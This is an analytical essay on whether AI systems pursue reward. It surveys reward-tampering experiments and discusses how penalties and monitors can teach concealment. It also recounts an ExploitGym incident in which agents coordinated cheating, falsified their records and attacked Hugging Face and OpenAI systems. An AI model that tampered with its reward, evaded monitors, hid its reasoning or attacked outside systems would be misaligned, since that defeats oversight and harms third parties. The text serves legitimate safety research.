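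Asking a system about its motives won't settle whether it aims at reward. A model that writes "this will get more reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. Its behaviour is more informative when the possible aims would lead to different actions.

| Situation | An agent that aims at reward | An agent that wants the button pressed | An agent that aims at the task |
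|---|---|---|---|
| It learns from a manual how to short the wire behind the button | Shorts the wire if the gain is worth the risk | Leaves the wire alone unless it has already tried this | Leaves the wire alone unless its goals are under threat |
| It learns that the visible button no longer delivers reward | Loses interest in the button at once | May want it pressed until its value function adjusts | Never cared about the button |
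| It gains control of the reward signal | Sets it to the maximum | Uses its control to keep the button in use | Fixes it at any value that protects its goals, or lowers it |
| It learns that rewards will continue but no longer change it | Keeps control of the signal | Still wants the button pressed | Has no further reason to interfere |

These predictions are simplified, and a real system may have several aims at once. The manual is probably the most useful of the four tests, but only on the first attempt. Once a system has tampered and received the reward, all three accounts predict that it may do so again, so a high rate of tampering no longer shows what the system was aiming at when it first tampered.

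## What have experiments and incidents shown?

Experiments give only limited help in deciding between Turner's and Cohen's differing expectations of trained systems. An agent can get an undeserved score by tampering with the inputs to its reward function or editing the grader, but it can also get one by exploiting a badly set task, which isn't tampering. Even an agent that tampers isn't necessarily a reward optimiser, since it may never have had to choose between getting reward and doing the task.

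### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a working version of the delusion box among its small test worlds. The agent walks around a grid planted with tomatoes and waters a plant by stepping onto its square. At every step each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent gets reward for each plant that looks watered. One square holds a bucket, which covers the agent's head while it stands there. Every plant then looks watered to the agent, but the plants keep drying out. A hidden score counts the plants that really are watered.

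Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high reward but low hidden scores, because they learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. This is input tampering, like covering the cleaning robot's lens with a cloth.

Any agent that maximised reward would do the same. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) estimates that the best possible gardener scores about 15 in this world and that using the bucket scores about 55, so honest gardening yields about 27% of the maximum. By the earlier rule for a takeover that takes time, an agent with 100 steps left should accept up to 73 steps without reward to gain control. The grid is at most ten squares wide, so reaching the bucket should take far fewer steps.

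The agents didn't need foresight to find the bucket, though. Rainbow started by moving entirely at random and phased out the random moves over 900,000 steps, so it must have wandered into the bucket many times, and each visit brought reward that made another visit more likely. Turner's account of training predicts this as well as Cohen's does. A network that had only learned to head for a particular square would behave like one that pursued reward. Telling the two apart would require moving the bucket or removing its reward.

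Leike and colleagues also question whether the test is fair, for a reason similar to Cohen's argument about evidence. The special square changes only what the agent sees, but as far as the agent can tell, it might be a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The agent would see the same thing and receive the same reward in either case, so it can't learn the difference from the reward.

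Çağatan and Zhao gave a text version of this world to four language models without training them on it. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible actions, but did not describe a goal or a reward.

| Model | Average reward (plants that looked watered) | Average hidden score (plants really watered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
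| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Only the bucket can make the two scores differ, so three of the four models must have spent some time under it, but they didn't stay there. Even if their shorter episodes of 50 steps halve the estimated maximum of 55, the highest score is only about half of what they could have got by staying under the bucket. Since the prompt had not described the reward, these models may have walked onto the square by chance.

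Good scores can be just as hard to interpret. Another world in the set tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score there, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on other worlds from the set. In one, a boat earns reward for each arrow it crosses in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models learned to shuttle back and forth over a single arrow. The fault lies in how the task assigns reward, since the models did not tamper with the reward channel. Shuttling earned the larger trained models about 22, only slightly less than the 24 or so earned by an untrained model that sailed around the track properly, so the reward gave little incentive to complete laps.

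### A need that the agent can reset

The agent keeps receiving reward for as long as it stays under the bucket. A reward with a fixed ceiling might be safer, because an agent could gain only so much by exploiting it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a reward modelled on drives such as hunger.

The agent moves around a small grid called DoorKey, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It has three needs, which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The agent's drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in its drive, or a negative reward if its drive rises:

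$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

When we add up these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, all the values in the middle cancel:

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

The agent therefore can't get more than 0.75 from relief, whatever it does and however long it keeps doing it, and discounting can't raise this limit. Reaching the goal gives a separate reward, which is close to 1 if the agent gets there quickly.

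Metoyer then gave some agents an action that sets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering again, because the action changes the reward function's inputs but not the function itself. Taking it on the first step gives the full reward of 0.75 at once. Later uses only recover the reward lost as the needs grew since the previous use.

The agents trained for two million steps per run using PPO, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers. Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO used normalisation, a standard step that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. A run counted as solved if, at the end of training, the agent had succeeded in at least 90 per cent of recent episodes.

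| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey runs, agents with the reset action solved the task 2 times out of 80, and agents without it 71 times out of 80. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

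Giving up the work is a bad way to earn reward in this world, so this result is poor evidence for the delusion box argument, in which agents give up their work for an easier reward. An agent that never reaches the goal can collect at most 0.75 in total. For each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found the shortest route to the goal and replayed it, pressing the reset at the start and sometimes again just before the end. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best such run earned at least 1.46 on every layout, even after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts.

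The best policy therefore tampers once or twice and then solves the task, as Ring and Orseau's agent would. The collapse happened because PPO failed to find this policy, and an agent that was better at maximising reward would not collapse.

The trained agents weren't skilled at tampering and chose almost at random from their seven actions. At the slower growth rate with normalisation on, they pressed the reset on only 6 per cent of steps, compared with about 14 per cent for a completely random agent. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

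Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts almost at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects nearly all the available relief. The trained agents got 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then drown out the rare large reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but 77 of those still failed in the end. Only 7 of the 77 had begun to learn the way there.

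This fits Turner's view that training doesn't produce reward maximisers, but that view shouldn't reassure designers much here. These agents weren't aiming at reward in any useful sense, yet they still performed badly when they could control their own signal. The relief signal helped when they couldn't reset it. With normalisation on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with only the reward for reaching the goal, and in all 20 when the slower-growing relief signal was added. When it could reset that signal, it solved DoorKey in 1 of 20 runs.

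A modest price per press was enough to restore the task.

| Price per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The penalty that works is surprisingly small compared with the 0.75 reward from the first press. This seems to be because picking up the key and opening the door relieve the same needs as a press, so pressing mostly brings forward relief that the agent would have earned anyway. On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the option to tamper adds only about 0.012 to the best possible total, and that the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds roughly that amount. He had expected PPO to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and to solve the task in only 3 of 20 runs. The agents also couldn't tamper with the penalty, which designers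 of a real system couldn't take for granted.

Metoyer recorded his predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which is a good reason to trust his account of the results. It is less clear how far the results generalise, because he used two small tasks, one algorithm and almost always the same settings. He didn't vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, although it is an obvious possible cause of the trained agents' almost random behaviour. He made the comparison on the 200 layouts only after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only a small part of it.

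### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting's proof, described earlier, requires an action that always yields the maximum observed reward. A language model that grades its own answers has such an action, because it can always give itself full marks. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model produces an answer $y$ and then a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is $g$. If its answers are imperfect, grading them honestly gives an average reward below 1, while always writing 1 gives a reward of 1 even when the answer is nonsense.

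Researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, the update rule in Turner's argument.

The experiment compares three ways of rewarding the model. In the control condition, the model does not grade itself, and an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward. In the honest condition, the model grades itself, but the reward still depends only on measured accuracy. In the self-grading condition, the model's grade is its reward. The honest and self-grading conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward.

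On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under self-grading, grade inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

Not all of this inflation came from the incentive. In the honest condition, where grades had no effect on reward, models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so control over the reward added something like 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may be due to how accuracy was measured. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the wording a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can get a low mark. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear, the honest models did not overrate themselves.

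The self-grading model controls its observed reward directly, without a sensor or grading program in between. But it can learn to give itself full marks without having reward as a goal, because whenever it happens to write a high grade, it receives a high reward, and REINFORCE makes high grades more likely. This would happen even if the model had no information that its grade was used as its reward.

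The models did not choose reward over the task, because in the self-grading condition a good summary earned no more than a bad one. Since nothing in the training favoured good summaries, the low accuracy isn't surprising. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades, but it may have just retained an ability it already had. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up, which seems unlikely here because correct answers earned nothing.

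The experiment shows that designers shouldn't let a model's own assessment determine its reward. Africa and Ting note that their models were small and that inflating a grade is a very simple kind of tampering. They also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

### From flattery to editing the reward

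The agents trained with a bucket, a reset action or a self-assigned grade could all tamper with their reward from the start of training, and if they did, they learned from the resulting reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, tests whether a language model that has learned milder kinds of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward, which is closer to Cohen's worry.

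Denison and colleagues trained models on a curriculum of tasks that they could game in increasingly blatant ways. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and the last one let the model change its own reward. Models that had learned to game the earlier tasks sometimes changed it, in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. When the researchers retrained the models not to game the early tasks, tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

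These models tampered with the reward function by editing the process that computed their reward, unlike the models that graded themselves. The tampering also carried over from other kinds of cheating. That makes it better evidence of something like foresight than the bucket, which an agent can discover by accident.

These models tampered in less than 1 per cent of trials, even after training that rewarded them for gaming their tasks. That rate is still well below Turner's 70 per cent threshold for a reward optimiser.

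Even a rate of a few in a thousand would matter a great deal if developers went on training such a model while it could still tamper with its reward. In the earlier REINFORCE arithmetic, a starting chance of one in a thousand was enough for training to make tampering habitual fairly quickly.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems and judged how well each study supports its conclusions. They found two independent studies that point towards reward hacking, including this progression from simple gaming to direct tampering. But they note that the rates are low and that nobody has confirmed the effect under natural conditions. They call the evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the property but has serious limitations, and the label isn't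 an estimate of probability. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since found a similar pattern. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report that draws on the magazine Fortune, describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes. After being rewarded many times for taking shortcuts, the model was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. Because stealing answers isn't the same as controlling a reward signal, the test is stronger evidence that cheating spreads to new situations than that models learn to pursue reward itself.

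### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real systems outside their assignment during an OpenAI test. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could exploit known weaknesses in software. An agent proves it has broken into a target by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data inside the target system, and an automated scorer then marks the attempt as a pass or fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some found ways to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

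The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August.

According to METR, OpenAI started the tests on 8 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not allow a break-in. It isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. The agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so discovered that other agents were running alongside them. One set up a shared message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Some cooperated on the intended solutions,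 but most of the messages were about ways to cheat.

Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to get past this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not built.

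The agents considered replacing the target with a version they could break into, falsifying the records of their own actions, and interfering with the scorer. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments on the scorer that put their own tasks at risk to help the other agents. METR found falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

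The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and grew out of this work. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, so they did not need to steal the answers. METR concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, a trade press article on the August reports, adds that some agents said the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, while a few refused. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and continued until OpenAI began to shut them down on 19 July.

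The incident included several kinds of misbehaviour. When the agents worked out the flags, they exploited a weak task, since the scorer accepted a correct flag however an agent had got it. They attempted input tampering by falsifying their records, which they believed the scorer read. If they had managed to alter the scorer, they would have tampered with the reward function. The break-in at Hugging Face was a separate kind of misbehaviour, a search for information about the channel. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by ITWeb, none of this improved the agents' scores.

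### Did the agents want the score?

The agents kept working for days after they had the flag because they thought the scorer would reject them. This is hard to explain unless they cared about passing, since an agent that wanted only to retrieve the flag would have stopped once it had done so.

Their behaviour also supports Cohen's first two assumptions, that an advanced agent would form hypotheses about its reward and see the value of testing them. Critics could reasonably doubt these assumptions in 2022. In July 2026 the agents read about their scorer, formed a theory of how it worked and organised a large research project to learn more. The theory was wrong, and submitting a single flag might have corrected it. However, some agents were trying to arrange ways to learn about the scorer after a submission, which suggests that they couldn't easily see the result.

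There are good reasons not to call these agents reward optimisers yet. OpenAI was measuring the models' abilities, so the score was probably not a reward the agents were learning from at the time. If they cared about it, they must have learned to in earlier training. They may also have valued a pass as a sign of success, like the player discussed earlier who wants to win the game and does not care about points for their own sake. But many of these agents clearly wanted to pass even by cheating, and that player would not want to win that way.

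The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk are also hard to explain if agents simply maximise their scores, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take the risk. METR offers a partial explanation. Some of the agents that took risks had already seen their flags and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it, so they may have thought they had little left to lose.

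Most importantly, an agent with an impossible task couldn't choose to do the task without reward, and the definition of a reward optimiser depends on that choice. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations, and lists reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation. Neither description settles whether the agents wanted to solve the tasks or only to get credit for solving them.

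Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the scoring scheme with two co-authors. Financiarul reports that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Knox thinks this incentive was probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour.

His view is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which an attempt to take control is worthwhile only if its chance of success $p$ exceeds the reward $r$ for honest work. On an impossible task $r$ is 0, so any chance of success justifies an attempt, provided that failure carries no extra penalty. If an honest report of failure had earned 0.2, an agent that cared about its score should have attempted a takeover only if its chance of success was above 0.2. But such a reward would also tempt agents to give up on hard tasks that they could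 have solved. ITWeb reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation had never been solved by any model, though some of those may be very hard rather than impossible.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report mentions it. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

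Other incidents suggest that the July attack wasn't a freak event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large AI companies' agents. Some defied their users' wishes, while others escaped from a test environment or presented false results. Financiarul, relaying Fortune in October 2026, reports more than 100 incidents in which agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. The two counts may well use different definitions. Neither comes with the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to work out how often agents behave like this.

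METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst cases with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. With that access, investigators could give these models tasks they can solve, tell them truthfully how the scorer works, and set up some of the tasks so that a real solution fails and an empty one passes. A model that regularly submitted the empty solution, without being told to maximise its score, would come much closer to meeting Turner's definition than the July agents did.

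## Does punishing attempts at control teach concealment?

Suppose the designers see their cleaning robot hang a cloth over its lens. They could give it a large negative reward then and after every later attempt. If the robot maximises reward, a large enough penalty should make covering the lens a bad choice.

The penalty for attempting control is itself a reward signal that arrives through the channel the robot is trying to control, so a robot that gains full control never receives it. And the designers can penalise only the attempts they notice.

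If the robot stops touching the lens after a few penalties, it may have learned not to want control, not to try when it will probably fail, or not to let anyone see it trying. In a closely watched training room, all three lessons lead to the same behaviour and rewards, so training can't tell them apart, just as ordinary experience couldn't tell the box from the camera.

The lessons lead to different behaviour when the owner goes away for a month. A robot that doesn't want control keeps cleaning. A robot that has learned not to risk failure covers the lens once it is confident that nobody can remove the cloth. A robot that has learned not to be seen may already have been covering the lens every night.

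The essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores and rewards based on human judgements are both examples. Such a function gives the same score to a robot that has no wish for control and to one that successfully hides its wish.

Training may even reinforce hiding. If some attempts at control succeed unnoticed, a robot that hides its attempts receives more reward than one that makes none, and the training updates make it more likely to hide them again.

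A few cases suggest that punishment isn't the only source of concealment. In the 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, described earlier, a model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them, according to Anthropic. The model had never trained in a setting where it could alter its reward, so no penalty in such a setting had taught it to hide.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

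A simple model, which is not from any of the papers, shows what a penalty can deter. Suppose the agent has $H$ steps left and earns $r$ per step for honest work. An attempt at control succeeds with probability $q$, and the agent then gets 1 at every step. If the attempt fails, people notice with probability $d$, end the agent's rewards and impose a penalty $F$. If it fails unnoticed, the agent goes back to honest work. The attempt is worth more than honest work when

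$$qH+(1-q)\big[(1-d)Hr-dF\big]>Hr,$$

which simplifies to

$$qH(1-r)>(1-q)\,d\,(Hr+F).$$

The left side is the expected gain from success, and the right side is the expected loss from getting caught. For $H=100$ and $r=0.6$, the expected gain is larger if the attempt's chance of success is above the figure in this table.

| Chance of detection after a failure, $d$ | $F=0$ | $F=100$ | $F=1{,}000$ |
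|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

If detection is certain, a penalty of 1,000 deters any agent that thinks its chance of success is below 96 per cent. The penalty would have to be 3,900 to deter an agent that thinks its chance is 99 per cent, and 39,900 for one that thinks it is 99.9 per cent. No penalty deters an agent that is sure of success, because it expects never to be penalised.

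A fixed penalty also deters an agent less when the agent has more steps left. With 10,000 steps left instead of 100, a penalty of 1,000 with certain detection deters the agent only if its chance of success is no higher than 64 per cent.

The condition also shows why punishment can encourage hiding. At $q=0.5$ and $F=1{,}000$, an attempt is worthwhile once the chance of detection is below about 4 per cent. If being careful cuts the chance of detection from 10 to 5 per cent, it is worth 1.5 units of reward with no penalty and 26.5 with a penalty of 1,000. A larger penalty gives the agent more reason not to try, but also more reason to conceal any attempt it makes.

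Designers can't make the penalty arbitrarily large, because monitors raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags honest work at one step in a thousand, a penalty of 1,000 reduces the agent's reward by an average of 1 per step. That is more than the 0.6 it gets from working, so the agent would be better off doing nothing.

They could make honest work more rewarding instead. With $r=0.9$, $q=0.5$ and $F=1{,}000$, an attempt is worth making only if the chance of detection is below about 1 per cent. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives some reason for optimism. It observes that when AI systems mainly want things like reward or success at their current task, people can often provide these with few resources. But it also warns that people may notice these systems misbehaving and never find the evidence incriminating enough to become much more cautious. In the model above,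 detection would not deter attempts if people failed to act on what they found.

### The case for punishment

The deterrence condition describes an agent that estimates its chances and plans accordingly, but a system early in training may do neither. On Turner's account, a penalty makes similar actions rarer in similar situations, and this could remove the behaviour before the system plans around the penalty.

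In the earlier REINFORCE example, honest work earns 0.6, and each tampering attempt that earns 1 raises the odds of another by about a tenth. If an attempt that people notice earns −1 instead, it cuts the odds by about a third, so tampering tends to die out when people notice more than 20 per cent of attempts. After ten noticed attempts in a row, a robot that used to try once in a thousand episodes would try about once in 55,000, which would give it few chances to discover which attempts go unnoticed.

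The 20 per cent figure is based on the assumption that every kind of attempt is equally easy to notice. Suppose the designers notice half of all attempts. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being noticed, whatever the method, the robot stops tampering. But if the designers always notice one method and never notice another, the robot stops using the first and uses the second more. The overall detection rate is the same in both cases, but in the second case the errors follow a pattern, so training rewards the method that goes unnoticed.

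In Metoyer's experiment, the penalty that got the agents back to the task applied to every press, so they had no such pattern to exploit.

Punishment might also change what a system values if, as Byrnes expects, it judges plans with a learned value function. After enough penalties, a robot might come to judge covering the lens as bad in itself, and so leave the lens alone even when nobody was watching. Similarly, a person who once fell ill after eating oysters may not want them again, even when they are safe.

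But what the robot comes to dislike may depend on what it notices just before the penalty. If the penalty arrives as the cloth touches the lens, the robot may come to dislike covering the lens. If it arrives the next morning, when the owner finds the cloth, the robot may come to dislike being found out.

### Penalising lies and stated plans

The closest experiment to the deterrence condition tests lying rather than tampering. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything has gone wrong, and the app can admit or deny that it recommended unsuitable content to children.

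Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Missed lies scored 2, truthful responses 1, and detected lies −1. They converted these scores into simulated human preferences, which favoured a missed lie over the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and trained language models on those preferences.

They compared two training algorithms. GRPO has the model write its own answers and reinforces the ones that score well, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

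| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught in labelling | Share of lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the models lied in more than 85 per cent of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, an average lie earns a reward of $0.3\times 2-0.7\times 1=-0.1$, much less than the truth. On average, lying earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The models must therefore have learned which lies to tell, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that their lies nearly always evaded the detector used in training.

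The same experiment supports the case for punishment. When the detector caught most lies, GRPO produced honest models even though a missed lie still earned twice as much reward as the truth. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the data contained too few missed lies for the model to learn from them. DPO held the rate of lying below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, probably because the model couldn't try out different lies and see which ones worked.

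The rate of lying also depended on a setting that keeps the trained model close to its original behaviour. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, strengthening this setting brought the rate down towards zero. But the original models had already learned to be honest, so staying close to them helped. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the most capable systems could use the setting this strongly, since modern training tends to weaken it. Their own models had at most 8 billion parameters. Giving training more accurate information about the rewards generally led to more lying at the same detection rate.

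In a March 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting. A monitor checked this reasoning for plans to cheat, and training penalised any reasoning that contained one. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Baker and colleagues observed cheating that the model's reasoning no longer revealed.

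Losing a model's written reasoning as evidence may be worse for designers than failing to stop the cheating. While a model writes down its plans, people have a good chance of noticing an attempt. If training makes the text uninformative, $d$ falls for every later attempt, including those unrelated to the original cheat.

### Random errors and blind spots

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small language model that could tamper with its own grader. The model wrote programs to solve coding problems. It earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 for passing the tests, but it could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody told it to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times and counted a run as reward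 hacking if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers nearly disappeared. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as reward hacking.

They then added a penalty whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model that judged the answer. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models learned to evade both kinds of monitor. The probe result matters for the argument about "behaviorist" rewards because it suggests that looking inside a system isn't enough to separate the three lessons if training also penalises what the probe finds.

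Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that gave the right answer except for random errors. At 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, these matched or beat the real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. The model couldn't learn to exploit the random errors because they had no pattern. This is good evidence that blind spots do more damage than a high overall error rate.

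With the 90 per cent monitor, Wong and colleagues calculate that cheating earned an average of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. These figures are consistent with a penalty of 3 and a model that solves about 35 per cent of the problems. If the model solves a share $s$ and the monitor's accuracy is $a$, the same calculation gives

$$3.5-3a\quad\text{for cheating and}\quad 0.5+3s-3(1-a)\quad\text{for honest attempts.}$$

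Honest attempts earn more reward when $a>1-s/2$. This formula isn't in the paper, but it shows that harder tasks require a more accurate monitor. The monitor must be more than 90 per cent accurate for a model that solves 20 per cent of its problems, and more than 75 per cent accurate for one that solves half.

When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, which raised the share the untrained model could solve from 20 to 49 per cent, only 60 per cent of the unmonitored runs hacked. Increasing the reward for honest work therefore reduced hacking even without any threat of punishment.

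Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavier ones suppressed it better, but with probes they also led to more evasion. Under the harshest penalties, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40 per cent of runs. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented one kind of evasion, but the models still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged answers gave no benefit with the language-model judge.

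Better design helped considerably in two other settings. In one, a medical chatbot could earn some reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. With a stricter threshold, easier questions and a more capable judge, the chatbot agreed with wrong guesses no more often than a model trained without that loophole, and its medical answers were just as good. In the other, a model could earn reward by writing biographies full of invented facts, and a similarly improved judge almost entirely stopped this. So punishment can work, at least for a small model whose loopholes the researchers already know about. A designer who doesn't know what cheating will look like can't easily check a monitor for blind spots.

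### Monitoring without a penalty

If penalties teach an agent to evade the monitor, designers could still use the monitor but keep its output out of the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the monitor's output to choose which part of the network learns from each answer.

The researchers add two sets of new neurons, called the "retain" and "forget" adapters, to a language model and leave the original network unchanged. Both adapters are active while the model produces answers. Both learn from answers the monitor doesn't flag, but only the forget adapter learns from flagged answers, at double strength. The retain adapter also trains alone on separate tasks where cheating is impossible. When training ends, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

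In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that reached a target. It returned both a solution and the test that checked it, and got full reward if the solution passed. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor could detect only one.

| Training method | Answers that cheated after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | More than half |
| Penalty on flagged answers | About 26% |
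| Delete the forget adapter, but let both adapters learn from every answer | About 22% |
| Monitor decides which adapter learns | Almost none |

The penalty removed the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, but the model learned another kind instead. A developer who relied on this monitor would have seen no cheating. With the routing method, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of answers during training, but almost stopped once the researchers deleted the forget adapter. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than before training.

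The routing method sets the penalty in the deterrence condition to 0 and lets the agent keep its rewards after detection. Detected cheating therefore earns as much reward as undetected cheating, so training does not favour concealment. The model kept using the first cheat it had found, which the monitor could detect.

This result is promising, but the method suits harmless cheating better than serious attempts at control, because it lets the model cheat throughout training and removes the learned cheating afterwards. The designers of a robot that might lock its owner out can't allow that behaviour even once. The monitor must also detect at least some of the cheating, since both adapters learn from whatever it misses. Ward and colleagues also tested the method on a much smaller model in six toy tasks, where it avoided hidden cheating every time. But in those tasks they penalised the version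 of the model they meant to keep, so these results are weaker evidence about monitoring without punishment.

### Safety training and changed instructions

Designers may discover cheating only after a model has learned it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in a realistic version of the reinforcement learning used to train the company's Claude models. The models they trained learned to hack their rewards and then began to misbehave more broadly. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

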